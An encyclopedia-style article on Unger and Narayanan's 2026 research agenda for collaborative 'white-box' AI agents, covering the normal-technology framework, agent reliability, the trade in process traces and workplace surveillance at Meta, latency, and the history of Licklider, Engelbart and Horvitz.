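# The "Steering AI Beyond Automation" research agenda

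## The essay, its authors and the question it asks

*Steering AI Beyond Automation* is an essay about what artificial intelligence research should aim at. The economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published it on 14 October 2026 in the online newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, with the subtitle "A Research Agenda and Plan for Action". They argue that AI researchers put too much effort into systems that replace people at work and too little into systems that work with people, and they describe technical problems researchers would have to solve to change this.

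Most of the argument depends on four terms. Automation means that a machine takes over a person's task, as the washing machine took over scrubbing clothes. Augmentation means that a tool makes a person better or faster at a task they still do. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) give the example of the stethoscope, which helps a doctor diagnose better while the doctor still makes the diagnosis. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools, with little or no instruction between steps. For example, an agent asked to book a weekend in Lisbon searches for flights, compares hotels, fills in the forms and pays. Technological determinism is the view that a technology develops along a path that people's choices hardly alter. A determinist would say that cheap engines made suburbs and motorways inevitable,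 whatever voters and planners wanted.

The first two definitions apply to single tasks, but people can easily start applying them to whole jobs. A calculator automates long division and thereby augments the accountant. When people disagree about whether AI "automates" programming or law, often some mean individual tasks and others mean the whole job.

Unger is a postdoctoral fellow at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The lab's profile, *Gabriel Unger*, lists a doctorate in economics from Harvard, a law degree from Yale, and research on how advances such as the IT revolution affect productivity growth, industrial concentration and the business cycle. Unger had already written about AI's economic prospects in "Economic Possibilities for Artificial Intelligence", one of 21 essays in the second volume of the lab's *Digitalist Papers*, published in December 2025. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) writes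 on an innovation blog that Unger discussed the arrival of AI in the context of half a century of mostly stagnant American productivity, rising inequality and falling trust in institutions. The Project Liberty Institute (2025), in *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*, highlighted Unger's argument that the economic outcome is still undecided.

Narayanan leads a team at Princeton University that studies how to evaluate AI agents. Narayanan's usual co-author is the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay gave the newsletter its name, but Kapoor is not on the byline of the October essay.

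### What Unger and Narayanan claim

Unger and Narayanan begin by asking how far AI is a project for automating human labour. Silicon Valley's dominant programme, which they see as academic as well as industrial, implies that it is almost entirely that. They see technological determinism behind the programme, in the assumption that AI has an inner logic that favours automation and that pursuing automation therefore means pursuing growth and profit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do on its own everything a person can do, would complete the programme.

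AI companies' stated goals largely support this. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AGI is central to the charters of several leading firms. The firms' products are more mixed, and some leave the user in charge of the work. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, mention OpenAI engineers who work with the farm-machinery maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on personalised advice about pesticides.

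Unger and Narayanan's position is more moderate than their title might suggest. AI, like any technology, can develop in more than one direction. One is total automation, and another is augmentation, which raises what people and AI models can do as a team. They accept that automation is sometimes good, and that some of its opponents defend a narrow, short-term interest in ways that hold back wider progress. But some of the attempts to automate all human labour look deeply unpromising to them on technical and economic grounds, and they think too much AI research serves those attempts rather than augmentation.

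The claim that too much AI research goes to automation is hard to prove, because it requires knowing both what share goes there now and what share should. Research on programming offers some evidence about the current share. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), a position paper, argues that much research on coding agents puts autonomous completion of tasks first, while the study of how people interact with these systems is left to a separate field, human-computer interaction. It warns of a future in which coding agents become more capable but fewer people know how to use them. The paper is advocacy and covers only one branch of AI research, though by Unger and Narayanan's account that branch has had a disproportionate share of developers' attention in recent years. A wider survey would be needed to show the same tilt across the whole field.

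Unger and Narayanan attribute the tilt toward automation to economic incentives and to the intellectual habits and culture of computer science. Acemoglu and colleagues, whose paper Unger and Narayanan link as a statement of the alternative view, give nearly the same two causes. They argue that leading firms expect a better return from technology that automates expertise than from technology that makes expertise more valuable, and that computer scientists treat AGI as their field's highest goal. The three add that, as economists, they have little to say about how to change the ideology of a scientific field.

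Unger and Narayanan think that computer science lacks a clear, systematic account of how to build AI for collaboration, and that criticising the dominant programme will not supply one. The essay therefore opens with the research agenda, which fills the first of its five sections. The agenda consists of four sample problems, including how to build agents that show their intermediate work and how to make agents fast enough for real-time interaction. The second section explains the motivation for the agenda, the third gives a short history of the ideas, and the fourth covers current debates in economics and policy. In the fifth, Unger and Narayanan propose steering AI from the bottom up, through the market. They call the research directions tentative and hope that others will turn them into a larger programme.

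They also report that a small but growing number of businesses have come to prefer collaboration after automation brought disappointing economic results. If so, the market is already correcting part of the imbalance, which would help the plan in the fifth section and somewhat weaken the claim that incentives favour automation.

### AI as normal technology

The new agenda is based on the picture of technical change in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. They call it "normal" to reject the idea that it is so unlike earlier technologies that their history is irrelevant.

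In Narayanan and Kapoor's restatement, a long causal chain separates a gain in AI's capabilities from a change in society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so individuals, firms and governments can intervene at many points. The chain has four stages. First, developers improve the underlying models. Companies then build products on them, such as coding agents based on language models. Next, early users learn what the products are good for. Programmers, for instance, began by letting AI write code from loose descriptions and later adopted more disciplined methods. In the last and slowest stage, organisations, professions and laws adapt to the technology. Narayanan expects this stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

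Narayanan compares AI agents that companies market as "drop-in replacements" for workers to the first electric generators in factories. Factories once ran on a single large steam engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric generator gained little. The gains came some 40 years later, after owners had realised that electricity let them put power wherever they needed it and had reorganised the floor around the assembly line, with new ways of hiring and training to match.

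The analogy supports the claim that change will be slow better than the claim that people can choose its direction. Factory owners took decades to find the layout that suited electricity, but a determinist could say they were always going to arrive at the assembly line. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument for the freedom to choose. They say the social effects of a powerful technology emerge from how people and technology interact, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. They cite the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described what 2026 would look like. His predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", in their words, but those about its social effects were on the whole wrong even in direction. This is one forecaster's record, and showing that social effects are hard to predict doesn't establish that anyone can steer them.

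In the October essay, Narayanan and Kapoor advised people to worry less about how fast capabilities grow and to concentrate on deployment. In this framework, Unger and Narayanan ask researchers to act earlier, by changing the models and products they build. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since people can act at every stage of the chain. But following the later advice requires more of computer scientists, who could conclude from the earlier essay that the important decisions belonged to somebody else.

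### The keynote in Seoul

Narayanan had begun to make that demand in July 2026, in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main meetings of AI researchers. In the annotated transcript, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues that the normal-technology framework fits the evidence so far, that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that jobs will still change radically.

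Part of the case rests on measurements of reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, and a company could then hand it those tasks. But it might instead fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, and the company could then hand it very little. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks the Princeton team examined distinguished between these two cases. The team therefore used two benchmarks to score both the accuracy and the reliability of models that three leading companies had released over roughly 24 months. Its ten to twelve reliability metrics covered consistency, robustness to small changes in the environment, an agent's ability to tell whether it had succeeded, and how much damage its failures did. Accuracy rose dramatically over the period, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

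Narayanan drew a distinction from this, between agents that automate and agents that collaborate, which leads directly to the October agenda. He told the keynote audience that developers treat the two as the same product, and make an automation agent by running a collaboration agent without a user. But the two need different qualities. A company that automates a process wants the same correct result each time, while a novelist who uses an agent to try out ideas wants variety. Narayanan concluded that developers should build the surrounding software differently for the two uses, and even train the models differently in the later stages.

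In this account, people are left with a job like a crane operator's, in which the machine does the heavy lifting and the person stays in control. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something a person can answer for. AI shrinks the second part, which was perhaps a third of the work to begin with, while the other two may even be growing. Narayanan calls the effect on the job as a whole amplification, even though much of the work at the task level is automated.

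The keynote mixes two reasons for preferring collaboration. The first is that agents are still too unreliable for many tasks that matter. Narayanan qualifies this with "for now" and hopes that reliability will improve, which would weaken this reason. The second is that people should stay in control even of systems that could run without them. Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian, whether or not the AI had good aims. This second reason would hold however reliable agents became. But it depends on a judgement about what kind of society is worth having, and a firm that can save money by removing the person from a process has no commercial reason to share that judgement.

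In a September 2026 note about a chart by the AI company Anthropic, which tracked how far its own research had been automated, Narayanan predicted that AI would take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. They would therefore remain a bottleneck, which Narayanan welcomes because it leaves enough points for human oversight. Whether AI will remain unable to do the work between tasks is an open empirical question, and developers have a strong incentive to try to specify that work too.

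Narayanan closed the keynote with a vision of human/AI "co-superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. Narayanan argues that people have always got most of their ability from learning and tools, and that AI is one more tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. On this view, the contest that matters is between people equipped with AI and AI acting alone. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that people can lose this contest, as they have in chess, where computers are now far better than human players. But they predict that relatively few real-world cognitive tasks resemble chess. Much of the October agenda depends on this prediction, because a person can contribute to a team's result only by adding something the machine lacks.

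### STABL

On 10 November 2026, within four weeks of the essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research body, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Rishi Bommasani, the third founder, is an AI researcher. The founders regard advanced AI as a transformative technology whose effects will arrive as fast as people and organisations change. They want institutions that both steady society and reform themselves, and a broad set of defences against AI's risks, centred on resilience, the most neglected of these defences.

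The founders place themselves on a chart whose axes are how seriously one takes AI's power to transform and how seriously one takes the obstacles between a capable system and its effects. Technological determinists, who take only AI's power seriously, expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles, and some of the industry's fiercest critics share that expectation. Those who take only the obstacles seriously treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL's founders take both seriously. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for example, they want to know how to make trials faster.

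"Determinism" has a slightly different meaning here than in the October essay, where Kapoor and colleagues use it for a belief about whether anything can hold back AI's effects. Unger and Narayanan use it for a belief about which way AI is heading. Someone who expects full automation to arrive slowly can reject the first belief and keep the second. STABL's outlook also does not imply a preference for augmentation. Its founders cite resistance to self-driving cars, which replace the driver, as a case in which attachment to the status quo impedes progress.

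The two programmes also involve different work. STABL's researchers will mostly measure how close AI has come to recursive self-improvement (AI that automates AI research itself), how fast AI spreads, and what slows its effects on society. They will also propose institutional reforms. Unger and Narayanan want researchers to design new kinds of agent. STABL has an organisation behind it, while Unger and Narayanan have so far only invited researchers to take up their agenda.

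An early result shows that a test can measure agents' abilities without guiding the design of collaborative agents. STABL's founders plan to use a project named CRUX to test agents on long, messy tasks without a single right answer. For a test of AI research, Narayanan explained in Seoul, the team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers have addressed in a paper they have not yet released. The agents cannot look up the answer, and those researchers can judge their work. By November the expert reviewers had rejected the agents' papers, and the team intends to repeat the test as models improve. The reviewers were judging the finished papers of agents that worked alone. Guiding the design of collaborative agents would require a different experiment, in which researchers tackle the same problems with and without an agent's help.

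## What the agenda asks researchers to build

Unger and Narayanan expect researchers who aim at automation to ignore the agenda's four problems or consider them minor. The account below covers only the first two, visible intermediate work and speed.

### White-box agents

Most of today's agents are what Unger and Narayanan call black boxes, because developers judge them on their final output. These agents generally don't show users their intermediate steps. Even when they do, the steps may mystify users because the agents work so differently from people. Developers also don't count the steps as part of performance, so they don't train agents to take good ones.

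A white-box agent would show its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, along with what Unger and Narayanan call "process artifacts", which would include drafts and working notes. Someone who can see an intermediate step can change it before the agent builds on it. Elsewhere in AI research, "white-box" usually means access to the numbers inside a model's neural network. Unger and Narayanan use the term for access to an agent's working materials, so an agent could be a white box in their sense even if nobody understood the network that drives it.

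These features of a black box need different remedies. If the steps are only hidden, a software designer can display them. If people can't make sense of them, developers have to train the model differently. If developers neglect the steps, they have to change how they score agents, because a test that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a right answer even when the steps behind it are absurd. A scrolling log of an agent's commands helps only with the first problem.

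Wang and Lu (2025), of Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, described much the same gap in *Interaction, Process, Infrastructure*. They found that users rarely saw the reasons for an agent's decision and could not revise a step midway. Many agents ran in command-line windows or virtual browsers, where the commands went by too fast to follow. They blamed the systems' architecture rather than any weakness in the models.

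Wang and Lu propose a "process layer", a lasting record of the work that both the person and the agent can read and edit. It holds the current understanding of the goal, the order of the steps and who does each, the operations, the drafts and past decisions, and a running assessment of how the work is going. A user could therefore reorder the plan or take over a step, as well as correct a result. Wang and Lu illustrate the design with a scenario about a product strategist, but leave open how to show so much without overwhelming the user. If they are right about the cause, engineers could make part of the change with existing models, without waiting for new training data.

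Safety is also an argument for white-box agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that industry guidelines, policy documents and on-screen messages tell users to audit, review and double-check what agents produce, but the mechanisms for doing so are "virtually absent". They add that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that checking requires, so they ask developers for designs that exercise the user's judgement as well as inform it. On their account, an agent that showed every step to a passive user would still fail, though more slowly.

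The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a company can get a white-box agent just by adding explanations to a black-box one. According to the essay, a tool either automates or collaborates in any one task, depending on its design and how someone uses it. A tool that fails to automate a task also makes a bad collaborator, because it gets in the way of the expert who has to catch its mistakes. Narayanan's keynote advice to design and train the two kinds of agent differently fits this view.

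### An illustration: reviewing a contract

In an invented example, a chain of bakeries is about to sign a 40-page contract with a haulage firm that will store its cream cakes and deliver them in refrigerated lorries. Clause 14 caps the haulier's liability for spoiled goods at £20,000 per incident. The chain's only lawyer gives the contract to an AI agent.

With a black-box agent, the review goes like this:

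1. The lawyer uploads the contract and asks for a review.
2. The agent works for 20 minutes while the lawyer does something else.
3. The agent returns the contract with eleven changes and a short summary. It has left clause 14 alone.
4. The lawyer either accepts the review or rereads all 40 pages.

The agent passed clause 14 because it assumed the lorries would carry dry goods, which a breakdown rarely spoils. The marked-up contract doesn't show this assumption.

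With a white-box agent, the lawyer has more to do:

1. The agent sets out what it takes the task to be and lists its main assumptions, including the one about dry goods. The lawyer corrects it.
2. The agent lists the documents it will compare the contract with. The lawyer strikes out an old contract that the bakery regretted signing.
3. The agent goes through the clauses and gives its finding, its source and its degree of confidence for each. It marks clause 14 as uncertain, because the wording doesn't settle whether a single fault at the haulier's cold store that spoils three loads is one incident or three.
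4. The lawyer rings the dispatch manager and learns that a load is worth about £15,000. Three spoiled loads would cost the bakery £45,000. The haulier would pay £20,000 of that if the fault counted as one incident, and all of it if it counted as three.
5. The lawyer tells the agent to count each load separately. The agent rewrites clause 14 and points out that the insurance clause has to change with it.

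The lawyer contributed the value of a load, which was in neither the contract nor the agent's sources. Collaborative agents depend on this kind of contribution, and the black-box agent gave the lawyer no chance to make it.

The white-box review also took more of the lawyer's time, because the lawyer had to stay with it throughout. Many firms would sensibly choose the black box for a routine contract with little at stake. A better black-box agent might have avoided the mistake by asking one question about the cargo before it started. The lawyer benefited from seeing the few assumptions on which the result depended. A 40-page contract involves hundreds, and an agent that listed them all would bury the important ones, so the designer's hardest job may be choosing which to show. The example also depends on the agent reporting its steps truthfully and on the lawyer being helped by seeing them,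 and both need to be tested by experiment.

### Why agents lack the steps

Unger and Narayanan partly blame training data for black-box agents. Developers train models mostly on finished work and have few process traces, the records of the steps and revisions that produced it. Unger and Narayanan give the example of a model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, with no data on how the painters made them. The model might generate a new picture in a similar style, but it could not talk anyone through making one.

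Many image generators work in steps, starting from random noise and gradually removing it until a picture appears. But a painter who watched this would learn nothing about painting, which is what Unger and Narayanan mean by steps that remain mysterious even when revealed.

Unger and Narayanan see software as the main exception. Programmers keep their code in repositories, archives that store each saved version with a record of who changed what and often a note on why. A huge number of repositories are public, and many also contain bug reports, tests and reviewers' objections. A model trained on them can learn the whole course of a repair, from the first complaint through a failed fix to one that worked. They think this is a big reason AI developers have concentrated on coding.

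Law, medicine and many sciences have no public, free and comprehensive equivalent. Courts publish judgments, but law firms keep their drafts and client advice confidential. Scientific journals publish successful experiments but seldom the failures that came before them. Hospitals must keep their detailed records private, and doctors may never record their reasons for ruling out a diagnosis.

The contrast is real, but Unger and Narayanan overstate it when they say that repositories contain traces of "every step" of development. Programmers often delete their failed attempts before saving, and teams settle many questions in conversations that nobody records. Software is not entirely alone either, since Wikipedia publishes the revision history of its articles and the editors' arguments about them.

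Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the distribution of employment and capital. They found that agent development centres on programming, while most people do other kinds of work. The comparison doesn't show whether development focused on programming because of the supply of process traces.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan offers another explanation for AI's strength in technical work, which is that AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can verify. Developers can test within seconds whether a program works, and can repeat such tests millions of times to train a model, but there is no similar test for a legal argument. If easy verification is the main reason for AI's progress in coding, records of lawyers at work will improve legal agents less than repositories improved coding agents.

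That would weaken the hope of quick gains in other professions more than it would weaken the case for white-box agents. A model trained only on tests can learn to reach right answers in ways no person would. To work in steps that a lawyer recognises, it probably needs examples of the steps lawyers take.

Process traces alone are not enough, however. Coding has the richest supply of them, but Narayanan still warned in the keynote of a "black-box temptation" with coding agents. He said companies want people to type an instruction and let the agent do the rest. Even if better data made it possible to build a white-box agent, a company would still have to want to build one.

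### The compiled-software thought experiment

Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, a file of instructions that a computer can run but people can hardly read.

Unger and Narayanan imagine a world in which open-source software never existed, so developers had to train coding agents to output binaries directly. A customer would describe a program and receive it, with no source code in between. They think software engineers would find this dystopian, and that such agents would replace engineers instead of amplifying their abilities. An engineer could not correct a faulty line, reuse a part in another program or work out why the software had rejected a customer's payment. Unger and Narayanan want every profession that lacks equivalents of source code repositories and today's coding agents to have them.

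The thought experiment gives good reason to think that capability alone doesn't determine what happens to workers. Two agents could write equally good programs, yet engineers could build on only one agent's work. This counts against technological determinism, because developers choose the form of an agent's output.

engrlog's blog post *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* quotes an enthusiast who expects AI to create binaries directly, and to make them more efficient than any compiler can. The blogger objects that a compiler preserves the meaning of what the programmer wrote, and that anyone can check its output against a formal specification, while a language model works by inference and offers no such assurance. If the objection holds, customers as well as engineers have a reason to keep source code.

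The thought experiment applies to other professions only if they have something that works like source code. In software, changing the source changes the program, because a compiler translates one into the other. Nothing similar connects a lawyer's memo to the contract it discusses, so crossing out a reason in the memo leaves the contract unchanged. A white-box agent would have to make that connection by redoing its later work whenever the user changed an earlier step, as the bakery's agent did with the insurance clause. A contract, unlike a binary, is already readable, but a legal agent's reasons for its wording are hidden. The agent would also have to show the reasons it actually relied on.

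The thought experiment also assumes that people keep reading the code. A team that accepts thousands of lines of AI-written code a day without reading them has source code but knows little more about its software than the engineers in the imagined world.

Unger and Narayanan describe how the engineers feel, but customers might feel differently. Someone who wanted a cheap program that worked might be content with a binary. The thought experiment can't show whether firms would pay for readable work, which is an economic question.

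### The trade in process traces

Unger and Narayanan describe a "quiet gold rush" for process traces from more occupations. They cite Mercor, a company devoted to collecting these traces, and Meta, which began recording its own employees.

Companies go to this trouble because they can't copy such material from the internet. In *Automation’s appetite for human traces*, Oderinwale explains that much expertise is so habitual that experts struggle to put it into words. When they do write down how they work, they usually do it afterwards and leave things out.

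Some companies therefore build simulated workplaces where models can practise. Oderinwale's main example is Mechanize, which launched in April 2025 with the aim of automating software engineering. Such training can teach models things that finished code does not. Oderinwale imagines a program that looks for new apartment listings and suddenly finds none, but gets no error message. A model trained only on code would try to fix code that isn't broken. A model trained on the way experts work could infer that the website had cut the program off for sending requests too often, and would space them out.

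Other companies own the tools that experts work in. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used the traces programmers leave there to build its own coding models. Harvey offers an AI tool for lawyers, and Abridge and OpenEvidence offer tools for clinicians. Oderinwale expects the tools that users trust to get their data as well. A tool that has learned someone's habits is also hard to leave, since the user can't take that knowledge to a competitor.

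Meta's programme shows how the collection can go wrong. Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (April 2026) reported on internal memos about a tool called the Model Capability Initiative. The tool would run on work-related apps and websites on US-based employees' computers, recording mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and taking occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data for agents that could do work tasks autonomously. According to Aesop Academy's summary of the Reuters report (2026), models still had trouble with things like drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts.

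These recordings are simple process traces. Oderinwale argues that a useful trace must filter out noise instead of recording every keystroke, and let a developer infer the intention behind an action. A log of clicks can teach an agent to operate a spreadsheet, but it would reveal little about why an analyst distrusted its figures. Meta's recordings would therefore help automate software use much sooner than they would help anyone build a white-box agent.

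Unger and Narayanan find it paradoxical that companies in this trade collect records of how people work mostly to make more black-box agents, which hide their own workings. The same records could train white-box agents. If the bakery's lawyer kept the white-box review on file, it could be used to train an agent to choose which assumptions to show the next lawyer, or equally to ask the dispatch manager directly and leave the lawyer out.

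Unger and Narayanan write that Meta studies its employees "the better to replace them". Meta's description is more ambiguous. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, foresaw agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. This could describe the kind of crane operator's job Narayanan hopes for, or a stage on the way to having no operator. The memo leaves open how many employees Meta would need to direct and review the work, and employees whose keystrokes go into the training data have no say in that.

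Many Meta employees objected to having their keystrokes recorded, and Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reports a petition with more than 1,500 signatures. Meta had assured staff that the data was "not used for any other purpose" than training its models. By early June, it let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request.

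Later that month the company paused the programme because data it had collected from employees had become visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described the programme as suspended in mid-September, a month before Unger and Narayanan published their essay.

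The employees had little legal protection. According to Aesop Academy, Ifeoma Ajunwa of Yale told Reuters that US federal law places essentially no limit on workplace surveillance. If an employer can refuse an employee's request for an exemption, the employee has not consented in any strong sense.

The problem extends to customers and bystanders. Oderinwale lists several disputes over software that people use at work. A class action accuses Otter.ai, which makes a meeting notetaker, of recording people who were not its users and training models on their conversations without consent. A lawsuit alleged that the design software company Figma had automatically opted users in to training on their work. LinkedIn and Anthropic changed their terms in 2025 to allow training on users' data or conversations unless the users opted out.

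White-box agents would also have this problem, and might make it worse. To learn to show its doubts and discarded ideas, a model needs records of people's own, which are more personal than mouse clicks and more damaging if they leak. In law and medicine, the records would also contain the secrets of clients and patients, whom an employer's agreement with its staff doesn't cover. Open-source programmers at least chose to publish their code, though many did so before anyone thought of training AI on it.

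Oderinwale wants shared infrastructure in which people pool such data for common benefit, and describes one research system that would let users carry a record of their work between applications. These arrangements could give the people who supply process traces some influence over how the traces are used. A promise to use the data for collaboration is a much weaker safeguard, because a model developer can later train a different agent on the same files.

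### Speed

Latency is the time a person waits for a system to respond. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a conversation in which one person leaves the room to think for 20 minutes after every question. The person asking is then, at best, delegating to the other rather than having a conversation.

The wait changes how people use the agent. Suppose someone needs a minute to read and reply to each response. If the agent takes 20 minutes to respond, they can fit fewer than three exchanges into an hour. If it takes ten seconds, they can fit about fifty. A person limited to three exchanges will treat the agent as a black box, packing as much as possible into one long instruction and leaving the agent to guess the rest.

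Speed therefore matters more for white-box agents than for black-box agents. In the bakery example, the lawyer waits for the white-box agent four times. If each wait is 20 minutes, the total is 80 minutes, compared with 20 for the black-box agent, and a busy lawyer would soon go back to the black-box agent.

Speed alone may not produce collaboration, though. In *beside you*, the blogger nibzard takes as a model a shared Google document, where two people type on the same page and neither waits for the other. The usual agent takes a prompt and works where the user can't see it. nibzard works for a firm that sells infrastructure for agents and admits to being partisan, but the comparison is useful. Co-authors may take all afternoon to finish a document, but they can work together because each sees the other's changes at once and can respond to them. An agent that needed 20 minutes for a task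 could offer something similar if it showed its work and accepted corrections along the way.

An agent can also act too fast. Wang and Lu saw commands rush past so quickly that users could not follow or intervene. A collaborative agent should respond quickly but work at a pace a person can keep up with, so developers would need to measure more than response time. Responding quickly can also reduce quality, since models often do better on hard problems when they compute for longer. Developers can test how much quality is lost.

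Some people who build agents instead want them to work with little human involvement. In *AI时代，每个新产品“不做Agent入口，就沦为其他Agent的数据”*, the journalist 赵 reports on a Stanford lecture by Lee Robinson, formerly of Cursor and now at SpaceX. Robinson expects agents that run for weeks or months at a time to arrive within six to twelve months. The agents he described try the cheapest or most reliable options first and interrupt the user only when everything else has failed. A 20-minute wait hardly matters with such an agent, because the user isn't sitting there watching it.

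Robinson also said that models usually do better than people at approving an agent's commands in a blind comparison. If so, a person who stays to approve each command only slows the agent down, and there is little point in making the agent respond faster. But Robinson has a professional stake in autonomous agents, and approving commands is a narrow job. The bakery's lawyer helped by knowing whom to ring about the value of a load. An agent that interrupts its user only as a last resort would have had no reason to ask, since it had already assumed an answer.

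## Earlier attempts to build computers as partners

Unger and Narayanan write that their view has deep roots in computer science, especially in human-computer interaction. Two texts from the early 1960s anticipate much of the October agenda, including its requirements for fast responses and a record of intermediate work. Both texts were about helping people think through problems too complex or too urgent to handle unaided, not about protecting jobs.

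### Licklider's symbiosis

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tracked how he spent his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how noise affects the understanding of speech, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. After hours of converting the figures, he found the answer in seconds. Licklider admitted that a sample of one person was inadequate, but he was embarrassed by how often he had chosen what to study based on whether the clerical work was feasible.

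Licklider proposed that computers do this clerical work while people were thinking. People would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle the rare cases that no programmer had foreseen. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and draw the graphs. He called this symbiosis, after the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other.

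The computers of 1960 could not work as partners because people had to wait too long for an answer. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives a sheet of numbers 20 feet long. The calculation itself takes only 47 seconds, but the battle is over by the time the sheet arrives. This is the latency problem in the agenda, and Licklider's solution was time-sharing, in which many users share one fast machine.

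Early researchers in artificial intelligence instead wanted machines to do the thinking. Licklider mentions a program that proved geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. In *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI*, Stefik (2023) distinguishes augmentation research, which aims to build computers that help people solve problems together, from AI research, which aims to build computers that do things for people autonomously.

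Licklider also distinguished symbiosis from failed automation. He wrote that in some large control systems, the operators mainly did whatever the designers had found infeasible to automate. He called such systems "semi-automatic" because they were meant to be fully automatic but fell short. By this standard, someone who approves an agent's commands only because the agent is unreliable isn't its partner.

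Licklider is only partly a forerunner of Unger and Narayanan, because he expected the partnership between people and computers to end. He thought machines might well outdo the human brain at most of its functions in due course, and he conceded that they would dominate thinking in the distant future. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected the years of symbiosis to be the most creative in history, but he saw them as a stage on the way to automation, whereas Unger and Narayanan argue for a different direction.

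Licklider's symbiosis would also have automated someone's work. He spent some of his time in 1957 telling an assistant how to plot graphs. A computer that plotted them would have augmented Licklider and taken over a task from the assistant.

### Engelbart's clerk

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) as a report for the Air Force. He treated a person and their tools, language, working methods and training as a single system, and he wanted to change the whole system rather than the computer alone. He argued that a new tool was of little use by itself, because people gained most when they reorganised their work around it.

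His main illustration is an architect who designs a building on a screen three feet wide, helped by a computer called the "clerk". The architect tries out shapes on a hillside site, and the clerk redraws the view. It calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect can decide what to do. The finished design goes onto a tape with the lists of specifications and considerations behind it, so that another architect, a builder or the client can explore the reasoning and add notes. A white-box agent's working materials would serve the same purpose.

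Engelbart also imagined software that could review a record of people's actions and identify the steps that had contributed most and least to the result. In his fictional account, team members find this scoring surprisingly good for morale. Unlike the Meta employees who petitioned against the recording of their keystrokes, Engelbart's fictional team was using the records to improve its own methods.

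He recommended starting with computer programmers because they work with material in an unambiguous form that a computer can process, are used to computers, and can test their results by asking "Does it actually work?" Better programming tools would also speed up the research. These reasons are close to the ones Narayanan gives for AI's strength in coding today. The concentration on coding is therefore weak evidence of a bias toward automation, since a founder of augmentation research also chose to start with programming.

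Engelbart insisted that researchers could build useful systems from existing machines, without waiting for more intelligent computers, if they redesigned the work along with the equipment.

### Acting, asking or waiting

By the 1990s, researchers on user interfaces disagreed about how much a program should do unprompted. Some were building agents that watched what users did and acted for them, while others wanted to give users better direct control. In 1999, Horvitz tried to combine the two approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the system can take the next step, and the system has to work out when to act.

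Horvitz's test case at Microsoft was LookOut, an add-on for the company's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user whether they wanted one, or do nothing. LookOut had learned to make these estimates from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

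The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help. Each option has one value if they do and another if they don't, and its expected utility is

*p* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if unwanted).

Horvitz gives no sample values, so those below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if unwanted | Expected utility at *p* = 0.1 | at *p* = 0.5 | at *p* = 0.9 |
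|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.60 | **0.92** |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.80 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 1.0 | **0.92** | 0.60 | 0.28 |

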